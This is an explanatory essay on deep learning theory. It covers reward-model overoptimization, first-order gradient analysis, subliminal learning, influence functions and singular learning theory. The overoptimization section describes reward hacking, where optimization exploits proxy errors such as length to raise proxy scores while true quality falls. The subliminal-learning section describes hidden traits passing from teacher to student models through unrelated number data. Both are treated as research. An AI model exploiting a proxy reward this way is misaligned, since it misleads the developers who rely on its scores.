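RLHF depends on a reward model that only approximates what people want. Training too hard against it eventually makes the answers worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against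 each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored its answers.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting gold score set to zero, the results followed

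best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. For best-of-n the peak is at d = a/(2b). As the proxy model grew, b shrank smoothly, which made it possible to predict the peak for other model sizes. The constants depended less regularly on the amount of preference data.

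Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from a theorem, as Cui and colleagues also did for entropy. The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning one. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held. This was a real prediction, but a shorter extrapolation than the increase in n suggests, because d increases by only 30%. They chose the formula for reinforcement learning after seeing the full curves. It implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so it must be wrong there, but a version without this defect extrapolated much worse.

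*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the second formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a gold score that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show which formula is right.

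### An upper bound mistaken for an equality

Gao and colleagues did not measure the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling. They calculated it from a formula that was standard at the time:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by score. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given one. The best of n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at u, compared with 1 for a single answer. Averaging ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the best-of-n density gives the formula. The calculation treats u as continuous, which requires that no single answer has a noticeable probability and that scores do not tie.

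*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. The actual KL divergence can be much lower. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, best-of-n almost always returns the better one when n is large, and its KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The same limit applies to long answers if a program marks each one as right or wrong and half of them are right.

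For free-form answers with finely graded scores, the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence is nearly exact as long as n times the probability of any single answer is small. Even when the formula is wrong, the error is harmless in some uses. Gao and colleagues' prediction for n = 60,000 relates the gold score to n, so correcting the KL values would not have changed whether it succeeded. A developer who wants a guarantee that a model has not drifted too far can also use the formula safely, because it gives an upper bound. The error matters when comparing methods at equal KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and correcting an overestimate for best-of-n would only widen that difference.

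### What do theorems about proxy rewards predict?

The simplest theory says that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then when the proxy score rises, the gold score rises by half as much on average. Gao and colleagues point out that the gold score should then never fall, but in their experiments it did. They suspect that optimization pushes the model towards unusual answers on which the proxy is wrong. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

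*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the result depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. Suppose one answer in 100 million has a proxy score at least 10,000 too high. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise answers as before raises the average proxy score by about 100 or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.13. So if errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty with almost no improvement in true quality. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, shifting 1% of answers to ones with errors above 10 raises the average by only about 0.1, at a KL divergence of 0.48. The paper proves that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the best policy under a KL penalty does improve true quality.

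These theorems describe the best policies under a penalty and do not imply that training will find them. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a broader result, a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues. It shows that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy that can never be gamed must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Almost any imperfect proxy can therefore be gamed, but the theorem does not predict how soon this will happen.

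Aouad and colleagues derive a more testable bound. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. If K is the allowed KL divergence, then for any t > 0 the average gain in true reward is at most K/t + ts²/2. Choosing the best t, much as one chooses the learning rate in the textbook bound for SGD, gives s√(2K). The amount of preference data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest, so the gain cannot exceed what one would get by picking the best of those. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

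gain ≤ s√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

They also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this bound, so the bound's shape can't be improved under their assumptions. The first limit explains why gold scores at first rise roughly in proportion to d. The second is a new and discouraging prediction about data. If p is 1, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 24%.

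Aouad and colleagues tested the shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The fits had an R² of 97% to 99% and held for noisy labels and different optimization methods. This supports the predicted dependence on data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule.

This result is weaker support for the theory's explanation. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair, but a reward model is useful because it generalizes to new answers. The bound also levels off as K grows, so it is consistent with the fall in the gold score but does not predict it. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted significantly worse than √(ln M), but those alternatives are easy to rule out. A constant plus a term proportional to ln M would be much harder to rule out, because between 3,000 and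 300,000 comparisons it can match √(ln M) to within about 3% of the total rise.

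## Do theorems about one small gradient step predict full training runs?

Ren and Sutherland explained the side effects of DPO by calculating what one small training step does to a model. This method, first-order analysis, works for any smooth quantity f that depends on the weights w, such as the loss on a new example. Moving the weights by a small amount Δ changes f by about ⟨∇f(w), Δ⟩. Gradient descent on a loss L makes the move Δ = −η∇L(w), so

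change in f ≈ −η⟨∇f(w), ∇L(w)⟩

If the gradients of L and f have a positive inner product, a small enough gradient step on L also lowers f, even when L and f measure unrelated things.

The approximation ignores the curvature of f, whose effect grows with the square of η. Suppose two weights u and v start at 0, and

L = ½(u − 3)² + ½(v − 1)²

f = ½(u − 1)² + ½(v − 1)²

The gradients at the start are (−3, −1) and (−1, −1), with an inner product of 4. The predicted change in f is therefore −4η, while the exact change is −4η + 5η².

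| Learning rate η | Predicted change in f | Actual change in f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.0395 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −4 | +1 |

The approximation also fails over many small steps if we keep using the initial gradients. At η = 0.01, f falls from 1 to 0.2 over the first 51 steps. It then rises, passes its starting value after about 160 steps and ends near 2. The approximation is accurate at every step if we recalculate the gradients, but the initial gradients give the wrong sign for the change in f over the whole run.

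If the curvature of f is at most β, a step on L is certain to lower f when

η < 2⟨∇f, ∇L⟩ / (β‖∇L‖²)

In the example this limit is 0.8. Nobody knows β for a network, so a theorem about "sufficiently small" steps contains an unknown constant, much like D and G in the bound for SGD. Even if the limit were known, the theorem would cover only one step.

### The theorem on subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then trained another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. After training, the student often named the owl as its favourite animal.

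Their theorem covers a simpler case, in which teacher and student start from the same weights w₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss L_T, and the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on inputs of any kind. According to the summary in *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), the student's update has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's, and the product is zero only in an exceptional case.

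The proof is short if the student minimizes squared error. Let Δ_T be the teacher's update and J the matrix of slopes of the student's outputs with respect to the weights at w₀. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about JΔ_T. The student's gradient step towards the new outputs is then

Δ_S ≈ ηJᵀJΔ_T

and its inner product with the teacher's update is

⟨Δ_S, Δ_T⟩ ≈ η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

Since Δ_T points down the slope of L_T, the student's step also lowers L_T when the product is positive and the steps are small enough, even if the student never sees the data behind L_T. The exception is when the teacher's update has no first-order effect on the outputs the student copies.

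The theorem gives no minimum size for the effect. It also does not cover students whose starting weights differ from the teacher's, because the two models then have different gradients and the inner product can have either sign. Transfer between such models would therefore not contradict the theorem.

### From one step to hundreds

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, a setting much closer to the theorem. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and learns only to copy the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It can then classify digits, although its training included no images of them.

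Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, measured 75.2% accuracy for such a student, but 9.5%, about chance, when the teacher and student started from different random weights. Both take many steps in this experiment, so the result requires the alignment to continue well beyond the first step.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with three auxiliary outputs, and the students averaged 55% accuracy across 100 runs. The gradient for copying the teacher and the gradient for classifying digits had a positive inner product on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. At that cosine, if the gradients are equally long, the condition above guarantees progress on digits only for steps about 130 times smaller than the usual limit of 2/β.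 The runs used Adam at an ordinary learning rate, so the guarantee doesn't explain their success.

Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of the student's gradient that pointed along the digit gradient whenever the two were positively aligned. The student copied the auxiliary outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. This is good evidence that the small alignment drives the learning. But the test was somewhat one-sided, because they left the gradient unchanged on steps where it made digit classification worse. Removing the component on every step would be a fairer control.

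Li and colleagues offer a partial theory of the whole run. They split each change in the student's digit outputs into three parts. One part always helps. The other two, which come from the drift of the weights and from the teacher's other training examples, can help or hurt, but Li and colleagues argue that they average out over many steps. That is an auxiliary hypothesis, though their measurements fit it. The effect of each step was noisy but persistently positive with shared starting weights, and near zero without them.

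Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, read the theorem as applying only to weights near the shared starting point. When they raised the teacher's learning rate, the student's accuracy first rose, because the teacher had learned more, and then fell once the teacher had moved too far from that point. This is as expected if a first-order approximation gradually breaks down.

Within that range, one step can predict the full run. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, calculated the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's total movement before training the student. In the small classifier, the cosine had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the final transfer. It did not reliably predict the transfer of preferences tied to single words in pretrained language models, where transfer did not depend on shared starting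 weights.

Shared starting weights are not strictly necessary in the classifier either. Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random hidden layers but kept its output layers the same as the teacher's, and it still learned to classify digits if there were enough auxiliary outputs. Randomizing the layer that produces the class outputs reduced accuracy to chance. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition, but they refute the common reading that shared weights are required.

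### What happens in language models

The effect can be large in language models. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured cats. The student then named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% before training and 2.9% after training on numbers from a neutral teacher.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same pattern for the skill of counting letters in words. A student built on the teacher's base model reached 59.8% accuracy, up from about 27%. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

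The theorem covers very little of this. In the main experiment with owls, the teacher got its preference from a prompt, so its weights were identical to the student's starting weights and there was no teacher update for the student to follow. The student also learned from sampled text rather than from the teacher's full outputs, and trained for many steps. The failure between different models is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it. Cloud and colleagues published the theorem together with the experiments, so it was not a prediction made before the results were known.

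Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found weak transfer between different models. They used versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differed in their random starting weights or in the order of their pretraining data. They trained many students on number sequences and counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

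| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four results were well above chance. Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, because the student's fine-tuning starts from its pretrained weights, and two models pretrained on differently ordered data no longer have the same weights. The weaker transfer in the other rows must have another explanation or depend on similarities the theorem does not describe.

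In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, including animal names. Pairs of different models then transferred the teacher's preference about as well as pairs built on the same model. But when the researchers removed the animal names from the loss in one version of the experiment, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be students learning the preference directly from the probabilities for those names, which can be explained without a theorem about shared weights.

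### Rival mechanisms

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain the case that the theorem leaves out, in which only a prompt distinguishes the teacher from the student. They found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, almost none of the preference transferred.

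They also made a testable claim about which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, how well an animal's vector worked as a direct intervention correlated at 0.75 with how strongly students came to prefer that animal. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia, but it disappeared when they controlled for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal, which weakens the case for steerability as the cause.

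Other researchers questioned whether the effect is general. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues traced the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small adapter for each weight matrix. The adapter's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change the matrix. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they tested the student with a system prompt different from the one used in training.

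Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened transfer at high ranks, so the cause seems to be restricting the update, not LoRA itself. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in a small model when they trained all the weights with plain SGD, although Blank and colleagues had concluded that SGD does not work.

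None of these results contradicts the theorem, which allows the alignment to be arbitrarily small. But they are evidence against the stronger claim that a helpful first step normally produces a visible trait after full training. Training all the weights by gradient descent is closest to the proof's setting, yet it needs orders of magnitude more data than training a low-rank adapter. The theorem shows why copying can transmit an unrelated trait, but how much is transmitted depends on the adapter, the data and the model, none of which appears in the guarantee.

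### Influence functions

Influence functions apply first-order analysis to the training data. They estimate how a trained model would change if one example were missing, without retraining it. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i, and suppose the weights minimize the average loss over N examples. If we add ε times the loss on example m, the new minimum satisfies

(1/N)Σ∇ℓᵢ(w) + ε∇ℓₘ(w) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives dw/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓₘ(w), where H is the Hessian of the average loss. As *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes, removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N. The estimated effect on any quantity f is therefore

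change in f ≈ (1/N)⟨∇f(w), H⁻¹∇ℓₘ(w)⟩

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that H has an inverse, and that the solution moves smoothly when the data change. A strongly convex loss ensures the last two, because its curvature stays above some positive constant.

The formula works well for a simple convex problem if the dataset is large. Suppose the examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each is ½(w − x)². The best w is the mean, 4. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the best w by 1.5, but the true drop is 2, so the error is 25%. With 1,000 examples the error is only 0.1%, because each example has a smaller share of the total and removing one is a small enough change.

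This protection can fail in a network because the formula divides by the curvature. Suppose there are 50,000 examples and the removed example has a gradient of 0.1 in some direction. If the curvature in that direction is 1, the predicted move is 0.000002. If the curvature is one millionth, the predicted move is 2, which may be far beyond the range of a first-order approximation. Practitioners usually add a positive constant to the curvature, which limits the size of the estimates but also changes what they estimate.

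*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), by Basu and colleagues, compared influence estimates across several image datasets and networks. The estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and very imprecise on ImageNet. Their quality also depended on weight decay and on the choice of test example. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) had already reported that the estimates become more sensitive to small changes in the test input as the number of input dimensions grows.

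Some of the mismatch may come from comparing against a single retrained network. That is a poor standard, because retraining with a different random seed can easily change a network's predictions more than removing one image in 50,000 does. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) first checked influence functions on problems that meet the method's convexity assumption, then examined the procedures researchers use to validate it.

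### Changing the target

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence-function estimates and retraining into five parts and measured each one. They found that the influence-function formula often approximates a different quantity well, the proximal Bregman response function. Calculating it involves starting from the trained weights and raising the loss on the chosen example, while penalizing changes to the outputs on the training data and large changes to the weights. The result describes a limited adjustment to the existing model rather than a new model retrained without the example.

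*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reaches the related but narrower conclusion that the formula can predict the effect of briefly fine-tuning a model on a slightly altered loss, but becomes less accurate as fine-tuning continues. The prediction in the two-weight example at the start of this section fails in the same way.

The choice of target matters especially for language models. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* has to approximate it. Retraining such a model once for every passage in its training data is also impractical, so a user who sees a ranking of influential passages usually cannot check it against retraining and needs to know what the ranking approximates.

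Two later papers restate the question instead of accepting the old formula's answer. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how the data affect the distribution of outputs over repeated training runs, since random starting weights and mini-batches can produce different models from the same dataset. It also recovers influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the training steps, without assuming convexity. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) treats the full training procedure, including the optimizer and learning-rate schedule, as one function of the weight on each example, and estimates how a model's outputs respond to those weights. This takes the path of training into account, but the method still assumes that small changes in the data weights produce controlled changes in the result.

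Whether such a change is progress depends partly on why researchers made it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues made it because, when training is random, no single model would have resulted from leaving out a given example. That reason holds whatever any formula predicts. Bae and colleagues instead identified a quantity that the existing formula matched. The match by itself is therefore an accommodation, and Lakatos would ask what else it predicts. Bae and colleagues argue that the new quantity can still reveal influential or mislabelled examples, which researchers can test by planting wrong labels and checking whether the method finds them.

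The change becomes an evasion if people keep using the estimates for the original purpose. Suppose an author wants to know whether a model could still reproduce a passage if its developer had never trained it on the author's book. A good approximation to the proximal Bregman response function does not answer this question, because the existing model has already learned from the book, and a model trained without the book might have learned the passage from other copies.

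The revised account of subliminal learning in small classifiers did better on this point. Brockers and colleagues no longer required the teacher and student to share starting weights, only to have compatible output layers. This condition implied that the student would succeed when only its hidden layers were randomized and fail when its class output layer was. Experiments that randomized one layer at a time could have contradicted either prediction.

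## Can an asymptotic Bayesian theory be confirmed on networks trained by gradient descent?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is an attempt to predict which solution a model will learn, based on how much room the weights have around each one. Sumio Watanabe developed it as a theory of Bayesian statistics, and AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with one of its main proponents, presents it as broad enough to cover deep networks. Two gaps separate the theory from ordinary training. Its central formula is reliable only when there are enough data for the smaller terms not to matter, and the formula describes Bayesian updating, whereas practitioners train networks by gradient descent.

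Bayesian updating does not settle on one set of weights. It starts from a prior density φ(w) over all possible weights. After n training examples with average loss Lₙ, the posterior density is proportional to

φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w))

A region of weights can have a high posterior probability because its loss is low, or because it contains many weights whose loss is fairly low. Classical statistics has a simple way to measure the volume of these weights, but it assumes that different weights always give different functions. Networks violate this assumption, and statisticians call such models singular. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged.

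### The learning coefficient

Suppose a model has a single weight w. If the loss is w², the values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε, a length of 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4). With ε = 0.0001, the length is 0.02 for w² and 0.2 for the flatter w⁴. The exponent of ε is the learning coefficient λ, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. When the loss rises quadratically in d directions and stays constant in the rest, λ is d/2.

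After n examples, the posterior barely distinguishes weights whose losses differ by less than 1/n. The probability of the region around a solution with loss L is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the room at ε = 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this probability is, up to a shared constant, the region's free energy. Watanabe proved that under certain technical conditions it is

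F = nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + bounded terms

where m is a whole number that equals 1 for both toy losses. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Since n grows faster than ln n, the posterior may favour a solution with a low λ at first, but it eventually moves to the one with the lowest loss.

### Pentagons and hexagons

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the formula on a network trained to compress six inputs into two hidden units and then reconstruct them. Only one input is active at a time, and the network represents each input as an arrow in the plane of the two hidden units. In one solution, six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. In another, five arrows form a pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth input.

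The hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and the pentagon 0.0687. The network has 18 weights, including biases. At the hexagon, the loss rises in every direction except one, because rotating all the arrows together doesn't change it, so λ is 17/2, or 8.5. The pentagon ignores one input, which leaves three more weights free to vary without changing the loss, so its λ is 7.

Chen and colleagues also included a constant for each solution, equal to half the squared length of its weights, because their prior favours small weights. The constant is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, and the table gives the free energy with and without it.

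| Examples n | Pentagon, nL + λ ln n | Hexagon, nL + λ ln n | Pentagon with constant | Hexagon with constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 50.3 |
| 500 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 | 120.7 | 113.3 |

At 500 examples, the two leading terms favour the hexagon by about 2.6 to 1, but including the constant changes the odds to about 6 to 1 for the pentagon. The predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon comes at about 445 examples with the leading terms alone and at 601 with the constant. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700.

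This is good evidence for the formula as a description of Bayesian learning. The researchers derived the losses and both values of λ without fitting them to the samples. However, they published the calculation together with the experiment, so there is no record of a prediction made beforehand. They say the constant terms are not well understood and assume that the prior contributes most to them. Without that assumption, the predicted switch would have come well before the observed one.

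The result for SGD is weaker. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting most of the runs they show in detail near a square of four arrows. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at solutions the theory identifies, and the estimated λ rose at every drop. But no run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon at that sample size. The posterior is computed over all regions at once, but SGD has to move from one to another, and a barrier of high loss can stop it.

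They therefore propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every switch during SGD training has a counterpart in the posterior at some n, though the reverse need not hold. Their analysis supported this for most of the switches they saw and was inconclusive for two. The hypothesis is hard to refute because a switch that lowers the loss will usually have a counterpart as long as λ rises.

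### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a typical network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it by exploring the weights around a trained solution w⋆. Their sampler takes mini-batch gradient steps, adds random noise to each, and pulls the weights gently back towards w⋆. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n/ln n) × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w⋆)

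If the loss stays low in a large region around w⋆, the noise raises it only slightly and the estimate is low. The formula gives the right answer for the toy losses w² and w⁴. Write t for n/ln n. If we ignore the pull, the sampler visits w with a density proportional to exp(−tw²) for the loss w², so the average of w² is 1/(2t) and the estimate is 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the average of w⁴ is 1/(4t) and the estimate is 1/4.

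Deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers, allow a stricter check because a theorem by Miki Aoyagi gives their exact λ. Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 of these networks, with roughly 1,000 to 100 million weights, and their estimates of λ were accurate across this range. *From Global to Local* (2025) later used such networks to compare samplers and found that those with adaptive step sizes did best.

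The check does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere. Lau and colleagues had to retune the sampler for each range of network sizes. Steps that are too small make the estimate too low, and steps that are too large make it too high or cause the sampler to diverge. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the pull towards w⋆ leaves the target unchanged. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some very flat solutions, although λ is always positive. For ordinary networks, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar models. When they did this for an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and better accuracy on new images.

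Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the estimator on other models with a known λ. In linear networks of limited rank, the estimates followed the predicted curve, but the fitted coefficients were about 13% too low. For polynomials, the estimates fell below the expected λ, which should be half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada attributes this gap to singularities created by restricting the inputs to a short interval, but the restriction should not change the exact λ, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

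A likelier explanation is that the sampler misses coefficients that barely affect the output. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the output by at most a millionth, so the posterior would constrain it only after more than a trillion examples. The exact λ counts that coefficient in full, while the estimate treats it as if the data did not constrain it.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves a related result that if a model's gradients hardly differ between two data distributions, the sampler follows nearly the same path on both, so the estimate can miss the difference between them. The quantity being estimated therefore depends on the scale at which the sampler explores. That scale may be the relevant one for a network trained on finite data, but the estimate then needs its own justification. *Estimating the Probability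 of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) directly estimates the volume at a chosen tolerance, instead of the exponent.

### Stages of development in transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked λ̂ during the training of two small transformers, a language model with 3 million weights and a model with 50,000 weights that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. The researchers divided each run into five stages at the points where λ̂ levelled off, then looked for changes in the network during each stage.

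In its first 900 steps, the language model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases, and by step 17,000 it had formed an induction circuit, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. No significant change appeared in the last stage of either run.

The theory suggested how to divide the runs, but it did not predict the number of stages, their timing or their content. Earlier work had already described induction circuits. A network changes constantly during training, so a researcher may find a change in any interval. Comparing the results with randomly placed boundaries would make the match more convincing. The evidence is stronger because repeated runs had similar stages and measures of curvature did not reveal clear boundaries in the regression model.

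The most surprising finding was that λ̂ fell during some stages. In the standard SLT examples, λ rises as the loss falls, and Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the falling stages is an open problem. But a lower λ at the same loss also reduces the free energy. A proponent of the theory reports predicting such stages from the free energy formula in mid-2023, before the experiment. That would count as an advance prediction, but only of the direction in which λ would change.

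A formula that allows λ to rise or fall is also harder to test. It rules out a rise in λ when the loss falls too little to offset it, but checking this requires a value for n. In Bayesian learning, n is the number of examples seen so far. SGD can make many passes through a fixed dataset, so it is unclear which number should replace n.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used the trade-off between loss and λ to explain why these transformers first approach ridge regression, a general method, and later switch to a solution specialized to their training tasks. The later solution has lower error and is more complex, as one would expect from the formula. Other researchers had already observed the switch, so the explanation accommodates a known result rather than predicting it.

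Lakkapragada tested a riskier prediction, that the drop in free energy determines how long a network takes to grok, or generalize after memorizing its training data. Of 500 networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the delay was only weakly related to the drop in free energy. In the toy model with arrows, the direction of the relation depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions. The failure is weak evidence against SLT itself, because the hypothesis takes its form from the theory of chemical reaction rates.

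Some recent work avoids the question of how SGD reaches a solution. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes an approach that treats the neighbourhood of the trained weights as part of a Bayesian model, whatever procedure produced them. Success with this approach supports λ̂ as a measuring tool, but not SLT as an explanation of why training found those weights. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) addresses this gap by analysing SGD with small learning rates near degenerate minima, but its results do not cover ReLU networks.

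*Patterning* (2026) makes λ a target when shaping what a network learns, because the posterior should favour the algorithm with the lowest λ among those with equal loss. Intervening in this way can test whether λ influences the outcome of training, which tracking λ̂ during a run cannot do.

### Are the dropped terms really small?

Commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* dispute whether the leading terms dominate in large networks. A critic objects that singular learning theory (SLT) studies the limit of infinite data, which is the opposite of having far more weights than examples. A defender answers that expansions like Watanabe's are common and highly successful in physics and elsewhere. The defender adds that nobody can rule out large lower-order terms at a given sample size, and that only experiments show where an expansion is valid. The defender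 also rejects the comparison of SLT with infinite-width limits, because much of SLT's mathematics deals with the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the average loss.

The critic accepts that this cannot be ruled out in principle, but guesses that Bayesian networks usually start to generalize correctly before the supposedly smaller terms actually become smaller. The critic thinks theorists can judge this without experiments, by estimating the terms or working out simple cases.

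A rough estimate supports the critic's worry. Doubling the curvature in one direction narrows the low-loss region there by a factor of √2, which adds ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, to the bounded terms. If one solution of a million-weight network is twice as sharply curved as another in every direction, its free energy is about 350,000 higher. With a billion examples, ln n is about 21, so its λ would have to be about 17,000 lower to compensate. Real solutions will not differ so uniformly, but terms that stay bounded as n grows can still increase with the number of weights. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes the same general objection, accepting that the theory is exact for large enough n but warning that the errors at finite n may be exponentially large in something like the number of weights.

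The critic also raises a case in which the leading terms do not help. Suppose learning discards all weights that misclassify a training example. A typical remaining solution lies inside a solid region of equally good weights, so its loss and its λ are both zero. If one function fills 1% of the prior and another fills a millionth, the first is 10,000 times as probable, and the bounded terms account for the entire difference. λ therefore cannot explain this simple form of Bayesian learning, though the case does not contradict Watanabe's theorem, which concerns a different loss.

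The critic is right that calculation can settle part of the question. In Chen and colleagues' network, which has only 18 weights, dropping a constant reverses the answer at 500 examples. But we can't tell from one small network whether the problem gets worse with size. Repeating the comparison with increasing numbers of hidden units would be a useful test.

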